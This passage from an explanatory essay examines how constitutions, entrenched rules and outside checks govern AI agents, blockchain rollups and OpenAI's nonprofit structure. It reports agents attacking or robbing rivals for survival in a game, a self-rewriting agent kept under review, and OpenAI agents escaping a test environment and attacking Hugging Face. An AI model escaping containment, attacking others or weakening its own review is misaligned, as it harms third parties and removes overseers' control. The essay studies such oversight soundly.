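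Rules in prompts can still have a strong effect. Kumar and colleagues put agents in a game that eliminated the lowest contributor every ten turns, which gave them a reason to attack or rob their rivals. When a constitution told the agents to be helpful, harmless and honest, the researchers recorded no conflict in ten runs. Another constitution, written by Claude 4.5 Opus, allowed attacks and theft if they were necessary for survival, and the conflict score under it was 9%. Perhaps the results differ from those of the market experiment because an agent can easily recognize an attack, whereas companies can divide a market through decisions that each look innocent.

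The enforced rules in *Institutional AI* were also fixed. If the companies had been able to amend the penalties, they might have voted to remove the ones that stopped them colluding, much as the attacker at Term Finance first switched off the timelock. A group that can amend its own rules needs to protect its enforcement software as well as the rules.

Ordinary software also handles vague rules poorly, so some designers want a language model to judge instead. Rizvi (2026), an independent researcher, tested this in *The Cognitive Penalty* with Qwen-3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on consumer hardware. The model judged ten real proposals from Optimism, a blockchain project, against the project's constitution, along with altered copies that had an added clause letting a foundation take tokens from people who had not voted for six months.

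The model was right in all 400 trials with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, it was right in 75.5% of trials with genuine proposals and 68.5% of trials with altered ones. Most errors were failures to give a valid answer, and it approved an altered proposal in only three of 200 trials. But every altered proposal contained the same clause, so the perfect score shows only that the model could recognize one kind of violation.

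### Designs with a protected core

Some designers let agents change many of their rules but prevent them from changing a core set. In *Ouroboros*, Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) describe a single coding agent they built that rewrites its own program, although several language models review each change before it takes effect. The agent cannot delete or demote principles 0 to 4 of its constitution. These include accepting shutdown by the operator and submitting changes for review.

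The owner of an Ouroboros agent decides whether it can change none of its own code, everything except protected files, or, subject to review, the protected files too. These protections therefore restrain the agent but not the owner, whose power is similar to that of an upgradeable smart contract's administrator. The agent does not control its emergency stop or spending limit.

The Ouroboros results do not show whether its core principles would survive an agent's attempt to weaken them. One copy, called Hope, ran for 161 days and made 1,085 changes to its own program. Reviewers recently blocked 63.5% of its attempted changes, so the review was more than a formality, though Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing models may share the agent's blind spots. They report that Hope never resisted a shutdown, but they did not test how it would behave if it tried to change a core principle.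 The system did very well on coding benchmarks, scoring 86.97% on one with Claude Opus 5, but those runs used frozen versions that could not rewrite themselves.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy of agents with different owners, governed by three levels of rules in smart contracts. People write the top level, which states the economy's purpose and limits, and the middle level, which sets the procedures for making and enforcing rules. Agents cannot change either level. They write only the bottom level, which covers matters such as budgets and deadlines for particular tasks. Before an agent-written rule takes effect, software checks whether it fits the top level.

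If the housing cooperative worked this way, its members could decide which roof to repair but could not change the rent clause or the voting threshold. The agents cannot carry out a two-step repeal because they have no power over the amendment rule. A panel of at least five people can still amend the top level. Ruan and Zhang accept that the design has no defence if that panel is corrupt and most of the agents are hostile.

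AgentCity, written by two people who work at the NetX Foundation, remains a proposal. When the design was published, the planned experiments with 50 to 1,000 agents were still in progress and the main language model had not been chosen. Only small pilot studies with five agents and simulated contracts had been run.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) applies the idea to buildings where agents represent tenants, owners and the electricity grid. A tenant's agent could agree to raise the normal temperature limit from 26°C to 27°C in return for payment. A higher limit of 28°C would be entrenched because it protects people outside the bargain. Changing the 28°C limit would require notice, the consent of every class of party and a human's approval.

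A separate program would check each command before it reached the building's equipment. In Ghoroghi's example, the operator's agent offers to cut the cooling on a hot afternoon. The program predicts a peak of 27.5°C, with a margin of error of 1.2 degrees. It rejects the cut because the temperature could reach 28.7°C, which is above the limit. The agent then offers a smaller cut, with a predicted peak of 26.7°C. The program allows this one because even with the margin the peak would be 27.9°C, just below the limit.

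Ghoroghi also suggests entrenching a rule if the worst harm from letting the present parties change it would exceed the worst harm from being unable to change it. The cooperative's rent clause might pass this test because future tenants cannot vote on it today. But the members would first have to agree on how bad each outcome could be, which may be no easier than agreeing on the clause.

This design is a research agenda with illustrative numbers, and nobody has tested it in a building. Ghoroghi, of Cardiff University, warns that the checking program would also make mistakes, some of them hard to find. A thermometer will show the error if the program allows a harmful command, but a harmless command that it refuses never runs, so there is no measurement to prove the refusal wrong.

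## Checking whether an organization still follows its charter

In Ghoroghi's building, a thermometer shows whether the temperature stayed under the limit. Most founding constraints are harder to check. Suppose a woman left the housing cooperative a house to let at affordable rents, and twenty years later her son wants to know whether it still follows its charter. He can make three checks:

- **Text:** He compares today's rent clause with the original.
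- **Power:** He finds out who can change the clause now, and with how many votes.
- **Conduct:** He looks at the rents that tenants actually pay.

The checks can give different results. If the committee lets empty flats at market rents, the clause and the voting threshold will still be intact. If the cooperative admits 240 new members who want to abolish the clause, the power to change it has shifted to them, although the text and the rents are the same. And if the members replace "affordable" with "at most a third of the tenant's income", the text has changed but the tenants may be better protected.

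### The wording of OpenAI's mission

In November 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit filed a tax return whose mission statement did not mention safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that the statement no longer included the word "safely". Fortune (2026) then reported that OpenAI had removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured. That is true of the statement in the return, but OpenAI has described its mission in several documents with different legal force, and the descriptions have never fully matched.

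The certificate of incorporation is the nonprofit's charter in the legal sense. OpenAI attached the 2015 version to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it filed with California's charity regulator. The certificate's purpose clause promises technology that will "benefit the public" but does not mention safety, although the form itself does. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the mission statements in the tax returns for 2016 to 2024:

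| Document | What it contains about safety |
|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation, 2015 | Nothing in the purpose clause |
| Tax returns for 2016–2020 | OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" |
| California registration form, 2017 | Almost the same words |
| Tax return for 2021 | OpenAI will itself develop and deploy "safe AI technology" |
| Tax returns for 2022 and 2023 | As in 2021, and the AI it builds "safely benefits humanity" |
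| Tax return for 2024 | Nothing in the mission statement |

The tax return therefore dropped a reference to safety that the certificate's purpose clause did not contain. Fortune also wrote that every earlier return contained the word "safely". Willison's comparison shows that only two did, though all the earlier returns included a promise of "safe" AI.

The new mission statement is a single sentence stating that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI had already used that wording in its 2018 statement of principles, the OpenAI Charter, where it also promised "safe and beneficial AGI". According to *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, the certificate also contained the wording by April 2025. OpenAI may simply have updated its tax return to match the certificate. But it had kept the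 longer statement in its returns for years after publishing the Charter, then dropped it within weeks of completing the restructuring.

The deletion is weak evidence that OpenAI has given up on safety. Further down, the same *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* still describes AI that "safely benefits humanity". The new company's certificate also requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, and that requirement has more legal force than a sentence in a tax return.

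OpenAI also deleted a phrase that may matter more. Every tax return from 2016 to 2023 described its work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but the 2024 return does not. That founding constraint is hard to reconcile with a company preparing to sell shares to the public. Willison points out that the US tax authority can use the mission statement to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption, so the wording has some legal weight.

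Comparing texts helps less when the purpose is vague. In its 2015 certificate, OpenAI said it would seek to open source its technology "when applicable". If it kept all its technology secret, it could argue that open sourcing had not been applicable. It would be even harder to prove that a product failed to benefit all of humanity.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building AGI would be easier to test. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the new company adopt the OpenAI Charter, which contains the promise. But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that the promise is not in the company's certificate, where it would be legally binding.

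### What a blockchain shows about power

A blockchain makes it easier to check who can change the rules. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe a common standard in which a proxy contract stores the address of its current code in one fixed place and its administrator's address in another. If the cooperative's deposit contract follows this standard, the son can read both addresses as they were on any two dates. A different code address means that someone has upgraded the contract, while a different administrator address means that the power to upgrade it has moved.

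These records have gaps. Not every proxy follows the standard, and Ethereum stores the compiled program rather than the readable source code, so he also depends on the developers to publish the source. The administrator's address doesn't identify a person either. If the treasurer gives her brother a copy of the key, the blockchain doesn't record it.

L2BEAT, a website that tracks blockchains built on top of Ethereum, turns such evidence into public ratings. It rates rollups, which process transactions in bundles and record the results on Ethereum. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* (2025) sorts them by how much power people still have over the code:

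| Stage | Who is in control | Minimum time for users to leave before an unwanted upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A few people or companies | None |
| 1 | Mostly code, but a Security Council can step in | 7 days, unless the council makes the upgrade |
| 2 | Code | 30 days, unless the upgrade fixes an error that the code itself has detected |

The tenant needed eight days to notice a decision and withdraw her deposit, so thirty would be plenty. At Stage 1 she would also have to trust the Security Council, because it can act without notice. L2BEAT therefore requires the council to have at least eight members, and at least 75% of them must agree before it can act.

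L2BEAT counts organizations as well as keys. Suppose a council has twelve keys and needs nine signatures, which is exactly 75% of the keys. If one company holds four keys and eight other members hold one each, the council has nine members. The company and any five others can supply nine signatures, so six of the nine members, or 67%, are enough, and the council fails the test.

*Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) analysed L2BEAT's data on 129 projects in July 2025. In 111 of them (86%), the operators could upgrade the contracts instantly, which gave users no time to withdraw their money first. The researchers also collected 32 incidents from 2022 to 2025 and found little sign of harm from such upgrades. They still consider instant upgrades a serious risk, because a single malicious one could take users' money. They recommend a delay of at least 30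 days for any non-emergency change to withdrawals or to how the rollup verifies its results.

The same study shows how an indicator can record that a rule exists without showing whether it works. Most rollups rely on one operator to put transactions in order. L2BEAT listed only 17 of the 129 projects as giving users no way around an operator that fails or refuses a transaction. Yet 19 of the 32 incidents were operator failures or slowdowns. In many cases users formally had a way around the operator, but it was impractical for ordinary people or depended on other parts that the same few people controlled.

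A project can also reach the top rating, Stage 2, by publicly giving up power. Aztec, a rollup designed for private payments, did this when its voters revoked all ownership of its main contract. The Defiant's *Aztec Reaches L2Beat Stage 2 After Governance Revokes Rollup Contract Ownership* reports that nobody can now change the code and that users can always withdraw. Earlier that month, someone took about $2.1 million from an older Aztec contract, three years after the company closed that service. The old contract's code was separate, so the theft does not show that the new one is unsafe. But L2BEAT warns that its stages measure decentralization, not security, and that a team could easily deploy a very unsafe project that qualifies for Stage 2.

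L2BEAT also amends its own rules. When it introduced stricter definitions in June 2025, only 26 of the 136 projects it reviewed kept their status as rollups or similar systems, according to Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication. In April 2026, L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* shortened the minimum time that some Stage 1 rollups must allow for challenging a false result, from seven days to five. A project can therefore move between stages without changing its code. Someone who compares ratings from two years needs to know which rules applied in each.

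### Company powers outside public view

Companies have no public record as complete as a blockchain, though their filings reveal a good deal. Only OpenAI's nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, but Not For Private Gain found in the company's certificate that both the nonprofit and a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove them. Shareholders may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit held about 26% of the shares after the restructuring. If every share carries one vote, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their own votes to remove a director the nonprofit supported. This is unlikely, but it would become easier if the nonprofit sold its stake.

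Other documents are secret. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, but its full powers are apparently described in a September 2024 board document that OpenAI has not published. Anthropic's trust agreement was also unpublished as of early October 2026. All three checks can miss secret terms for a while. For example, the cooperative could sign a private contract requiring it to propose deleting the rent clause if it ever misses a loan payment. Until it missed one, its charter, voting rules and rents would all look the same.

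### The report card on OpenAI

In October 2026, a year after OpenAI's agreement with California, critics published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades OpenAI on its duties under the law and the agreement, including nonprofit control and AI safety. The critics do not give their names at the top of the page, but they refer to a letter they sent in May to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, about weak safeguards for the nonprofit's independence.

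They judge that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The agreement required the nonprofit to have two separate directors within a year. It already had one, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the second on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. The nonprofit's other nine directors sit on both boards.

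Anyone can verify the first half of that verdict by counting, but the second half depends on what the attorneys general intended. They settled for two separate directors when they could have demanded a majority. Yet California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says the concessions ensure that OpenAI will use charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritize safety. Two directors cannot guarantee either outcome if the other nine disagree with them.

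The critics also object to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which its leaders hold shares. They cite a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip maker, about two months after the agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and another director held shares in Cerebras. These shareholdings are a good reason to examine the contract, but they do not show that its terms were bad for OpenAI or its mission.

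The report card criticizes OpenAI for removing safety from its mission and dissolving four safety teams. In its summary, all four closures come after the restructuring, but in its details they span roughly two years, about twice as long as the agreement had existed. The critics also cite OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

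Not For Private Gain (2026) examines that incident in more detail. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". About 700 agents later took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. This is strong evidence of poor supervision but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, because nobody outside the company knows whether directors put profit ahead of the mission or whether the safety committee heard about the earlier warnings.

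Some evidence favours OpenAI. Kolter testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay to a model's release and met no resistance. After the attack OpenAI announced new safeguards, slowed some of its training and asked California for stronger safety rules, including independent audits.

Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit remained in control of the business and now had a direct path to major resources. In a letter to Bonta's office that May, OpenAI (2025) had accused earlier critics of "serious misconceptions" about its commitment to its founding principles. Both statements predate the report card by at least a year, so they do not respond to its criticisms.

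Critics who choose their criteria after the event can pick the ones that the organization has failed. Not For Private Gain reduced this problem by publishing five indicators in November 2025, just after the restructuring:

| Indicator | Position by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Directors on both boards keep their two duties separate | OpenAI had not explained how they do this |
| The nonprofit appoints a new, independent director with relevant expertise | Christiano joined on 9 September |
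| The nonprofit appoints an independent and qualified chief executive | It had not appointed one |
| The safety committee has enough staff and experts | No public evidence of any dedicated staff |
| OpenAI gives the public more information | The committee's full powers were still unpublished |

Only the second indicator was clearly favourable, and the agreement had set a deadline for that appointment. Most of the other entries record missing information rather than proven failures. Not For Private Gain is not neutral, since it opposed the restructuring and one of its authors used to work at OpenAI. But its conclusions are easier to check because the criteria were fixed in advance.

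A promise with a deadline can also be hard to check. OpenAI committed to reviewing its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide when a model is safe to release, at least once a year. By September 2026 the text was 17 months old and did not reflect the company's new corporate structure. OpenAI had promised to review the policy but not necessarily to update it, so the unchanged text doesn't prove a breach, though it suggests that any review was not very thorough.

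### Reports on the public benefit

Delaware also requires public benefit corporations to send shareholders a statement at least every two years on how they have promoted their public benefit. The board chooses the goals and the standards for measuring progress, and no outsider has to verify the results unless the company's own rules require it. The company does not have to publish the statement, so the people the company is meant to benefit may never see it. Shareholders may have the least interest in complaining that the company puts profit first. Researchers also have difficulty studying how good the statements are because companies can keep them private.

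The attorneys general required more from OpenAI, which must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general's staff at least every quarter, and members of a nonprofit committee twice a year. Officials can ask about matters that OpenAI would not publish, but the public has to trust them to ask the right questions.

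OpenAI still judges itself on one important matter, the independence of its directors. A majority must be independent, but the board decides which outside interests would compromise a director's judgement. The cooperative would have the same problem if its committee decided which of its own members had a conflict of interest over rents. The attorney general's right to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense is a better arrangement, because the nonprofit pays for the experts but does not choose them.

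An annual report can also contain many figures that reveal little about conduct. If every director on both of OpenAI's boards attended the required yearly training, that would show they had followed a rule, but not that they had ever put the mission before the company's profits. Emergence World had better evidence for detecting deception, because it could compare what an agent told others about its credits with a complete ledger. The nearest equivalent for the cooperative would be a list of the rent for every flat.

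Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI's first report to include specific figures for the safety committee's money and staff that readers can track from year to year. It also calls for OpenAI to disclose when the committee delayed a release or demanded changes. These disclosures would reveal more about conduct than the figures would, since a committee with twenty full-time experts could still approve every model it reviewed. However, a year without delays could mean either that the committee was passive or that every model was safe.
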